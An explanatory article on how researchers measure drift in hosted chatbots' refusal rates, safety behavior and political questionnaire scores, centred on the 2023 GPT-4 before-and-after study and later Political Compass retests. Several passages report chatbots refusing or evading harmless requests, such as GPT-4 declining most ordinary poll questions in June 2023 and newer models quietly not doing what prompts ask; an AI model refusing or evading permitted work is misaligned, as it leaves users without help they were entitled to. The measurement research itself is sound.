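# How Refusals, Safety Behavior and Political Leanings of Hosted Chatbots Have Changed Since 2023

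## What can change behind a chatbot's name, and how a change is measured

A hosted chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, is a conversational program that runs on its company's servers. Each uses a large language model, a statistical system that learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Because the service runs on the company's servers, the company can replace or adjust any part of it at any time while the name and the chat window stay the same.

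Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how much these changes affect a chatbot's answers, mostly by asking the same chatbot the same questions at different times. An early test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, found large changes between March and June 2023. Later studies have looked at how often chatbots refuse (decline all or part of a request), how they handle sensitive subjects such as self-harm or elections, and where they score on political questionnaires. The usual word for such a change is drift, which means any change over time in a system's answers to the same questions, whether or not the company intended it, that is larger than the difference between two runs on an unchanged system.

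### What answers under the name

A person who opens ChatGPT uses a model and many systems around it. The model is trained in two stages, a long one on text and then post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it declines. Companies often replace the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model in May 2026 and offered its stronger personalization first to some paying subscribers on the web. By October, the name GPT-6 covered three models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers to most paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, users of the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra.

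The company also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see, before every conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off.

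A test that Anthropic (2026) runs on its own models shows roughly how much these instructions matter. The company sends Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and a second Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% with no added instructions and 95.7% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where the system prompt applies. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 97.9% and 99.0%, a much smaller gap. Because a Claude model does the grading, the scores themselves are not an independent measure. The gap between the two settings is stronger evidence, because the evaluation was the same in both.

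Many services add a moderation filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, reconstructed ChatGPT on the assumption that a user sees an answer only if the model produces it and OpenAI's filter does not flag it. If that is right, a stricter filter raises the refusal rate even when the model has not changed.

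Chatbots can also use routing, the automatic choice of which model handles a message. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a different model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. Turley said the switch is temporary and happens message by message, in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also uses signs of distress from earlier in the chat to decide whether a request that looks ordinary on its own calls for more caution. A researcher who sends each prompt in a new chat will never trigger that behavior. Usage limits can also cause a switch. OpenAI has used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

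Web search and memory add another kind of variation. With search on, an answer can change because the news changed, even if the company did nothing. With memory on, the service carries facts about the user from one chat to the next, so two people asking the same question on the same day may get different answers.

A company can change any of these parts, except the content of the web, without telling anyone. OpenAI announces many changes, but sometimes only afterwards, in some cases because it had not known of them itself. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question under two settings, and by mistake also under a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For other changes, outsiders can find no announcement. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations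 score 40 decisions of US presidents and 15 invented reforms, twice a day for 30 days, through the ordinary consumer apps. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5's scores were markedly more neutral. The share of presidential decisions it scored at exactly zero, normally between 0.2% and 2.5%, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released the next version. The published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev could not establish the cause.

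### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that one-off audits, which test a system at a single point in time, are not enough because chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized. Answers vary by chance and also because companies adjust models and system prompts. Most answers disappear, and researchers cannot later find out how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. Other software, such as filters, alters what reaches the user, and memory makes the service differ from person to person. Metaxa and Engler say researchers should therefore build systems that send chatbots the same questions daily or weekly and save the replies.

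The argument seems strongest on ephemerality, because a researcher who misses a week cannot collect that week's responses later, even with more money or access. Its other points need some qualification. "Dynamic" covers both random variation, which a researcher can average out by repeating a question on the same day, and real change, which same-day repetition cannot reveal. More frequent testing does not really solve the problems of embedding and personalization, because querying a bare model every day does not show what the consumer app's filter does or how the chatbot answers a user with two years of stored memories. Metaxa and Engler also have a stake in the answer, as they work on such a monitoring system.

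### Snapshots, and why they differ from the app

Most studies use the application programming interface (API), the channel through which other companies' software exchanges text with a model, rather than the consumer app. Through the API, researchers can usually request a snapshot, a version that the company promises to keep fixed. Many snapshots have a date in their name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but the newest often do not. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra" as a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates with its 4.6 generation of models but, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, still ties each name to a single set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

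One exception in OpenAI's API is "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved that pointer in June, August and October 2026. If a study used "chat-latest" without recording the date, readers could not tell which model it tested.

A chatbot's behavior can change even when its name refers to a true snapshot, whose weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) can still change, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. OpenAI made a larger change in September 2026. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how the service encoded images, without changing the models' names, and advised developers who send images to run their evaluations again.

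Still, the API removes most of what makes the consumer app hard to study. It has no consumer system prompt or stored memories, and search runs only if the developer turns it on. But researchers who use the API are no longer testing what the public uses. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API, so for months afterwards researchers studying "GPT-4o" were testing a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose. API access is also temporary. OpenAI plans to shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, outside researchers will generally have to rely on saved replies.

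### Three comparisons that look alike

Suppose a researcher sends 200 prompts to one snapshot in January and the same 200 in June. The weights should be identical, so a difference beyond chance suggests that either the software around the model changed or the company changed the weights despite promising not to. This test is a good way to check whether a snapshot is as stable as the company claims. It doesn't show how ChatGPT changed over those months, because ChatGPT may have gone through several models.

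Comparing successive snapshots of one product, by contrast, shows what the company's revisions did. The researcher can run the old and new versions on the same afternoon with the same settings, which rules out many accidental differences. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that went into the new version, so it cannot separate new training text from new post-training. A result from the API also may not carry over to the app. In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views slightly less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% of the time against 45.7%), but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%). A headline about "Claude" could accurately have reported either an increase or a decrease. Questioning the consumer app at two dates is a looser form of the same comparison, in which the researcher may not know which versions were involved.

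Comparing two products on the same day, such as ChatGPT and Claude, shows how they differ but not whether either has changed. It is easy to mistake a difference between products for a change over time, for instance by comparing a 2023 result for one company's chatbot with a 2026 result for another's, or by testing the free plan one year and the paid plan the next. Vasilyev's data suggest how misleading this could be. On a scale from −5 to +5, scores that Gemini and the Claude models each gave 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while most pairs of different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day.

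### Taking the measurement

A repeated measurement must use exactly the same prompts each time. Dai and colleagues, whose system AI Watchman repeats its prompts on a schedule, asked models to repeat the text of Wikipedia articles and used a fixed revision of each article so that later edits could not affect the result. If several prompts go into one message, their order must also stay the same. In Vasilyev's experiment, the items came in a new order each day, but both runs on the same day used the same order. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the reordering. A researcher with only one run a day would probably have mistaken it for drift.

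Researchers then have to decide what counts as a refusal. In a full refusal, the chatbot declines the whole request. In a partial refusal, it does some of what the user asked and declines the rest, for example by explaining how a poison works but not how to obtain it. In an evasion, it neither openly refuses nor answers, for example when a user asks which of two policies is better and gets a paragraph on why people disagree. In a reply with an added warning, it answers but also advises the user to see a doctor or check another source. Studies that report a response rate, the share of prompts answered directly, usually group refusals and evasions together in the remainder. Two studies that classify replies differently can therefore report quite different figures for the same set of replies.

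Dai and colleagues read through the first batch of replies from each model, listed phrases such as "I can't repeat" along with the error messages that some systems return, and counted any later reply containing one of them as a refusal. This method takes little work and anyone can check it, but it has two weaknesses for measuring change over time. A list drawn up from the first batch may miss a refusal that a later version words differently. The refusal rate also excludes replies that didn't openly refuse but failed to do what the prompt asked, which the researchers found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. If a company trains its models to evade requests instead of declining them, the measured refusal rate will fall faster than users' chances of getting an answer improve. Some refusals also have little obvious connection with safety. In the first batch from GPT-4.1, the model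 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals.

Researchers can use a judge instead of a phrase list to label replies. Human readers handle evasive replies better, but they are slow, and at least two should label the same replies so that researchers can report their agreement. A judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers, can label thousands of replies in an hour, but it is also a hosted system and can change in the same ways as the chatbot under study. The safest approach is to save every reply and have one version of the judge model label the replies from both dates together.

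Even when every response is classified correctly, a fall in refusals is ambiguous. The chatbot may have become less cautious about harmful requests, or it may have stopped mistakenly refusing harmless ones. Telling these apart requires testing harmful and harmless prompts separately. When Anthropic tested its small model Haiku 5.5 as a coding assistant, it used 61 requests that break the company's rules and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Refusals of the forbidden requests rose from 66.6% for the previous Haiku to 84.3%, while help with the permitted ones rose from 88.7% to 98.9%. If the two sets are combined, the share of requests that got no help rises from about 39% to about 43%, which makes the model look slightly more cautious and hides both improvements.

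### Telling a change from chance

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail an hour later. Repeat-run noise is the difference between two runs of the same questions on an unchanged system, and it is the baseline for judging any other difference. In Vasilyev's data, the answers to two identical requests on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral's chatbot.

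The amount of noise in refusals varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Dai and colleagues sent four of their prompts to GPT-4.1 100 times each. The model refused the article "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused in the regular runs, 75 times. If a prompt has a 75% chance of refusal, single runs on two dates will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even if the system hasn't changed. A few borderline prompts can therefore produce what looks like a change of policy.

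A paired test deals with this by following each prompt separately. In an invented example, a researcher sends the same 200 prompts to a chatbot in March and September. The chatbot refuses 60 in March and 52 in September, so the refusal rate falls from 30% to 26%. Of the 200 prompts, 18 go from refused to answered and 10 go from answered to refused. The other 172 have the same result both times, so they don't help show the direction of change.

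If nothing had changed, each of the 28 switches would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is therefore the chance that 28 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10. The chances of 18 through 28 heads add up to 0.092, and doubling that to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p of about 0.18. An unchanged system would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so the researcher cannot tell the fall from chance. The chatbot may still have changed, but 200 prompts with one run each were too few to settle it.

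You can't see this from the net figure alone. If 8 prompts had switched from refused to answered and none had switched back, the rate would have fallen by the same 4 points, but p would be below 0.01.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that prompts switch independently of each other, and often they do not. If 15 of the 18 concern the same election, one new rule about elections could account for all 15, but the test would count them as separate changes. Vasilyev avoided part of this problem by making the day the unit of analysis. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on six days when it also gave an unusual date for the end of its training data. To see whether chance could explain the match, Vasilyev compared the real grouping with all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29. For Opus 5, the odd days had been found in the data themselves, and a researcher who picks out the most striking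 week and then tests it will nearly always find something. Vasilyev therefore tested a split at the next version's release date, which did not depend on the data.

### How answers become a political score

A political questionnaire turns answers to a fixed list of statements into a position on a scale. The best known in this research is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test adds up the answers to produce two scores between −10 and +10, one on an economic scale from left to right and one on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Whether such scores measure anything stable in a chatbot has been disputed since 2024. The scoring itself can mislead because it has no natural way to count a refusal.

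When a chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse, whether its politics appear to shift can depend on how researchers score refusals. Suppose a test has ten economic statements, and each answer is scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). In the spring, a chatbot answers six, for a total of −6, and declines four. In the autumn, it gives the same six answers and also answers the other four, two at +1 and two at −1. A researcher who averages only the answers given will report a move toward the center, from −1.0 to −0.6. One who counts each refusal as zero will report −0.6 both times.

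## March to June 2023: the first before-and-after test of GPT-4

In July 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, published the first before-and-after test of GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how two versions of GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, the older model that also powered ChatGPT, responded to the same prompts. The first draft covered four tasks, including recognizing prime numbers and writing code. The researchers later added an opinion survey and several other tests, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in March 2024, according to Price (2024).

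The versions were snapshots of each model from March and June 2023, which OpenAI offered through its API. These dates refer to the models, so the researchers could have started testing after March. As with any comparison of snapshots, the results exclude anything the consumer app added. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead sent ChatGPT the same benchmark questions every month, and some of them every day, to catch smaller changes that a few fixed versions would miss.

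Two of the tasks concern refusals. In one, Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions that they thought a chatbot should not answer directly. These included requests for illegal ways to make money, instructions for making an explosive and justifications of sexism or racism, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In the other, they asked 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

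| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Average length of those replies, in characters | 652 | 141 | 354 | 298 |
| Survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

### The sensitive questions

Chen and colleagues read every reply to the sensitive questions and recorded whether it was a direct answer, so evasions counted the same as open refusals. GPT-4's response rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. The June version of GPT-4 was also harder to trick with a well-known role-play prompt designed to get around refusals.

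GPT-4's replies shrank from about 650 characters to about 140, partly because it gave fewer direct answers and partly because its refusals became shorter. In the paper's example, the March version wrote a paragraph explaining why it would not help, while the June version wrote only "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that". Users with a legitimate reason for asking therefore learned less about why they had been refused. GPT-3.5's refusals also became shorter, though the average length of its replies fell much less.

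The wording of GPT-4's refusals also became harder to influence. In a separate test, the researchers sent GPT-4 the sensitive questions and told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model". The March version followed the instruction 74% of the time and the June version 19%.

The paired test requires the number of questions that switched in each direction. Chen and colleagues report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the answers extracted from the two versions differ. It was 16% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3.5, the same as the net changes (21 − 5 and 8 − 2). If the mismatch rate compares the labels "answered" and "not answered", the figures can only be equal when every switch went the same way. GPT-4 would then have stopped answering 16 questions and GPT-3.5 would have started answering six, with no switches in the other direction for either model. The chance that 16 tosses of a fair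 coin all land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^16, or about 0.00003. For six tosses it is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03.

The result for GPT-4 holds even if that reading of the mismatch rate is wrong. In the least favorable case, GPT-4 would have refused in March all five of the questions it answered in June. Then 21 questions would have switched from answered to refused and five from refused to answered, which still gives p of about 0.0025. In the same worst case for GPT-3.5, eight questions would have switched to answered and two to refused, which gives p of about 0.11. So GPT-4 almost certainly became less willing to answer these questions, while the evidence that GPT-3.5 became more willing is weaker and depends on what the mismatch rate counts.

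The size of the change is less certain. If the 100 questions were a random sample of all such questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's response rate would be about 14% to 30% in March and about 2% to 11% in June. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, and GPT-4's behavior on questions about similar subjects may have changed together. A single run per question also can't show whether GPT-4's behavior on a particular question changed lastingly or the question was borderline and happened to go the other way.

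More importantly, the set had no harmless questions, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the June version would also have refused to help a chemistry student or someone researching racism. The opinion survey partly fills this gap, because its questions were harmless and GPT-4 stopped answering most of them too.

### The opinion survey

The survey questions came from OpinionQA, an existing dataset built from public opinion polls. Chen and colleagues kept its multiple-choice format and added an instruction to pick the best single option. The options included "Refused", so a model could decline either by choosing that option or by writing that it had no opinion.

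GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. (One chart in the paper gives 23.4% for June, a difference of about 20 questions.) For example, when asked about the future standing of the United States, the March version answered that the country would be less important in the world. The June version called the question subjective and replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

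When GPT-4 still gave an opinion in June, it was usually the same one as in March. The two versions' answers differed on 79.2% of questions, and the fall in the response rate accounts for 75.5 points of that. If two refusals count as a match, GPT-4 replaced one opinion with another on at most 3.7% of questions, or about 56. It gave an opinion on about 330 questions in June, so at least five in six of those opinions matched the March version's. The questions it still answered may have been the less contested ones. A political questionnaire given to the June version in this format would probably have produced few answers to score.

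Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 answered nearly everything in both versions, but 27.5% of its answers changed. This is the best-controlled result in the study, because Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure how much its answers varied between runs. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%.

If GPT-4 had not changed, answers from the March and June versions should have differed about as often as each version's own answers differed when the questions were repeated, an average of about 4.9% of the time. They differed more than five times as often. Each version's own rate comes from a single repeat, but with 1,506 questions that is enough to rule out noise as the main explanation.

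Refusals cannot account for most of the change either. GPT-3.5 left 5.7% of the questions unanswered in March and 3.3% in June. Even if those were entirely different questions, they would explain only 9 points of the 27.5. On at least 18.5% of the questions, or about 280, GPT-3.5 gave different opinions in March and June. Its response rate rose by only 2.4 points, so a study that tracked refusals alone would have found little change.

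The mismatch rate counts every changed answer the same way, whether it moved left, moved right or was about a question with no political side. The result is good evidence that an update can change many of a model's stated opinions in three months, but it is not evidence that GPT-3.5 became more left-wing or right-wing.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) independently found similar instability in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They used ChatGPT to generate answers in place of human survey respondents, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Because this task called for other people's views instead of the model's own, the result makes it less likely that the earlier instability was peculiar to the prompt Chen and colleagues used.

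### The argument over whether GPT-4 had got worse

Before the study came out, users on OpenAI's developer forum complained that GPT-4's reasoning had weakened and its results were poorer overall, according to VentureBeat. Some suspected that the company had altered the model. On 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and suggested that heavy users start to notice flaws they had missed before, The Decoder (2023) reported.

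The study appeared a few days later, and its most striking result concerned prime numbers rather than refusals. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by itself and 1). The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Fortune (2023) mistakenly reported these figures as GPT-4's accuracy over many attempts at a single number, 17077, which was only the example printed in the paper. Many readers took the drop in accuracy as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

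Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model gains its capabilities in the first, long stage of training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for the same model. Its behavior depends heavily on post-training, which is much cheaper and which companies redo regularly. Behavior is therefore likely to change often, and a wrong answer to one prompt doesn't by itself show that the model has lost an ability.

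Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called everything composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their account, the default guess had changed, but none of the four versions usually did the division needed to check whether a number was prime. The March version of GPT-4 would list the possible factors, state that none of them worked and call the number prime.

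When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to their test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The drop is still large, but the earlier June score of 2.4% had suggested a collapse, and 51% is about what random guessing would score on an even mix of primes and composites.

The revised numbers also suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor went a little too far in calling all four versions "equally awful". If half of the revised set was composite, and the results for primes stayed about the same, the March version must have got roughly 70% of the composites right. The difference probably comes from which composites each team chose. To prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excluded all but about one in twenty of the composites in their range. The revised set included easier ones, such as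 4323, which is divisible by 3, although the March version got that one wrong, writing that the division left a remainder. So on ordinary numbers, the March version did clearly better than guessing, but the June version did not.

In another test in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was no worse at answering straight away, but it no longer gained much from being told to reason. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that behavior had changed more than capability, though users who relied on the instruction still got many more wrong answers.

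The programming results support the same conclusion. With formatting marks removed from the code, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With the marks left in, the share fell to 10%, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in them, which made the programs fail.

Both sides largely agreed that the models' behavior had changed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the study did not accuse OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose, and Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behavior can harm users as much as a loss of ability, because it breaks prompts and software that used to work. In an October 2023 talk, they said that users now needed slightly different prompts to get the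 same capability. Willison, a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, thought that OpenAI's failure to document its changes might be the more important issue.

The criticism of the prime-number test does not undermine the results on refusals, because counting how often GPT-4 answered a question doesn't require knowing whether it could have. It is debatable whether more refusals made the model worse. Chen and colleagues present the survey as an example of GPT-4 getting worse at following instructions, since it had been told to pick an option and didn't. One could equally see it as an improvement that a chatbot used by millions of people stopped giving its opinions on public questions.

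### What OpenAI said about the change

OpenAI had announced the June versions on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It described the new GPT-4 as improved and able to call outside software tools, but did not mention refusals. Developers who used the general name "gpt-4" would move to the new version automatically on 27 June. They knew the date of this abrupt change in advance, but had no warning that the model would decline far more opinion questions.

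On 20 July, while the argument continued, the company added a note to that announcement. It said most of its measurements had improved, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It listed refusal behavior, instruction following and factual accuracy among the things it was trying to improve in new versions. It also promised not to change dated snapshots and kept the March ones available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned. A spokesperson declined to comment on the study when Scientific American asked about it.

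The note confirms that OpenAI was working on refusals in general, but it doesn't explain these results. Chen and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a "stronger safety layer" in June, but they were guessing from the replies and had no information from inside the company. Their guess is reasonable for the dangerous requests, but it is less obvious why a safety measure would stop GPT-4 from answering poll questions. The June version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI announced on the same day, became no more reluctant on either task, so the cause does not seem to have been a single new policy that OpenAI applied to both models.

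OpenAI complicated the matter further in December 2023, when it responded to new complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazy". In posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any such change "certainly isn't intentional". It also said that training is unpredictable, and that two runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in "refusal behavior" and "even political bias", according to CIO Dive. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* (2023) also reported that OpenAI tests new models before release, including on real users, but that a fault affecting only some prompts can take a long time to find.

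If that is right, a study of two snapshots has to account for more than the noise between repeat runs. Running GPT-3.5 twice shows how much one finished model's answers vary, but not how much two models would vary if OpenAI trained them in the same way with the same aims. Outsiders can't measure the second kind of variation because the company normally releases only one of those models. The fall in GPT-4's answers is therefore solid evidence that the June version behaved differently from the March version, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI had decided it should.

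## 2023 to 2026: political questionnaires repeated on successive ChatGPT versions

The Stanford and Berkeley test showed that GPT-3.5 changed its answers to more than a quarter of poll questions between March and June 2023, but it did not measure whether the new answers were more left-wing or more right-wing. Political questionnaires measure this by counting each answer toward one side. Researchers began giving them to ChatGPT within a week of its release on 30 November 2022, and several groups have since repeated them on later versions. On the Political Compass Test, the versions they tested have scored as economically left and socially libertarian. It is much less clear whether later versions are closer to the center than earlier ones.

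### The lean to the left in early 2023

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT three questionnaires and told it to reply only with one of the listed options. The questionnaires were the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties (38 statements), its Dutch counterpart (30) and the Political Compass Test (62). The paper's headline total of 630 statements consists of these 130 plus 500 repeats from five further rounds of the German and Political Compass sets.

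On the German questionnaire, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens most closely (72.4%) and the party the researchers label Nationalists least closely (38.2%). The Dutch Greens were also the closest match, at 47%. In extra rounds of the German questionnaire, the researchers reversed the order of the statements, made them more formal, negated them and translated them. The Greens came first or tied for first each time.

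One of the extra rounds repeated the original prompts in the original order. ChatGPT's match with the Greens fell to 65.8% and its match with the Nationalists rose to 44.7%, so the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 21. If this round had come from a later version of ChatGPT, a researcher could easily have reported a large move toward the center.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT political tests on 5 and 6 December 2022 and found that it leaned left. About two weeks later, three of the four tests put it nearer the center, and Rozado suspected that OpenAI had adjusted it. After 9 January, he gave it 15 tests, and 14 put it on the left. He then described the December results as preliminary and based on limited data. OpenAI may have changed the model twice in five weeks, but a few single runs are not enough to establish that.

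Even the two January baselines for ChatGPT, taken within weeks of each other, differ by about two points on the economic scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a critical review of such tests, places the result of Hartmann and colleagues at about −7 on the economic scale and −5 on the social scale, and Rozado's at about −5 on both.

Changing about three answers is enough to move the economic score by two points on its scale from −10 to +10. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) lists the weight of every answer under a scoring method from earlier research. Only 18 of the 62 statements count toward the economic score, and switching one of them from "disagree" to "agree" moves it by 0.5 to 1 point, or 0.67 on average. The social score rests on 43 statements (one statement counts toward neither score), so one switch moves it by only about a quarter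 of a point. A version that changes its answer on whether the rich are too highly taxed, and on two or three similar statements, can therefore seem to have shifted considerably.

Repeating the test reduces the part of this problem that comes from chance. Motoki et al. (2023) collected 100 answers to each question, then used a bootstrap to estimate how much the result depended on which answers happened to come up. A computer drew answers at random from those collected, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculated a score. It repeated this process 1,000 times. If the 1,000 scores are close together, chance in the individual answers matters little. The team still found a significant and sizeable lean to the left, so the early finding did not depend on chance variation in the answers.

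### The retest of May 2023

On 13 May 2023, Fujimoto and Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan gave seven of Rozado's questionnaires to a newer version, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. They used the API, ran each questionnaire 20 times and took the most common answer to each question. On most of the questionnaires, the political lean was much weaker than Rozado had found (*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, 2023).

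| Questionnaire | Rozado, ChatGPT in January 2023 | Fujimoto and Takemoto, March 2023 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRLabs political coordinates test | about 30% left, 45% liberal | 2.8% right, 11.1% liberal |
| Political spectrum quiz | 75% left, 30% libertarian | 16.9% left, 4.9% authoritarian |
| Political Compass Test | about 50% left, 50% libertarian | 30.0% left, 48.2% libertarian |

The Political Compass Test is the exception, and Fujimoto and Takemoto suggest this is because it has no neutral option, unlike the other questionnaires. On the IDRLabs test in English, the model answered most questions with "neither agree nor disagree", which pulls the score to the middle. On the Political Compass Test, it still landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. Its social score was almost the same as in January, and its economic score was about two points closer to the center, no more than the difference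 between the two January baselines.

The retest is good evidence that the March snapshot often declined to take sides when it could, but weak evidence that the opinions it did express had changed. When two answers were equally common, the researchers used the more opinionated one, so the rule for ties cannot explain the neutral scores.

Fujimoto and Takemoto thought that OpenAI's updates probably explained the different results, since the company had promised in February to reduce bias. But their method also differed from Rozado's. He typed questions into the app, while they used the API, put the list of options in the system prompt and repeated every question. Rerunning the January version with their method would have shown whether the updates mattered, but by May that version was no longer available.

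They also gave the IDRLabs test in Japanese. The model took sides on most questions, but its total score was fairly close to the center, at 11.1% left and 8.3% liberal. A score near zero can therefore mean that a chatbot avoids giving opinions or that it gives many opinions that cancel out, so two versions with the same score may treat users quite differently.

### A rightward shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

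In the largest of the repeated tests, Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), a team from Peking University and Renmin University, gave an adapted Political Compass Test to earlier and later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran it more than 3,000 times and analyzed the scores with a bootstrap, as described in *“Turning right”?*. According to Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, the team prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones, kept the default randomness setting and sent the prompts from three accounts.

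All the versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the later ones were further to the right by a statistically significant margin. The shift appeared on both economic and social issues and was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*.

With so many runs, a shift can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Suppose a version's economic score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers run two versions 1,000 times each. A difference of 0.09 points between the averages would then be statistically significant. One changed economic answer in every eight runs would be enough to produce that difference, and no user would notice it.

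A bootstrap over repeated runs estimates only how much the results would vary if the same researchers asked the same questions again in the same way. It doesn't account for the effects of using other statements or wording the instructions differently, or for the variation between training runs that OpenAI described in December 2023. Because of that variation between training runs, the later versions' shift to the right could be real even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

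A newer version could also score further to the right because it answers less consistently. With the weights Levy Yeyati and colleagues published, a program that picked among the four options at random would average 0.04 on the economic scale and 0.00 on the social scale, almost exactly the center. A version that answers less consistently than its predecessor will therefore drift toward the center even if its political leaning hasn't changed. Because the earlier versions started on the libertarian left, that drift would look like a move to the right on both scales. Averages can't distinguish less consistent answers from more right-wing ones, so a researcher would need to check how often each version gives the same answer to the same statement.

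#### User interaction and training data

Liu and colleagues say that they controlled for user interaction and that the shifts were "not directly linked to changes in training datasets", but both claims are true only in a narrow sense.

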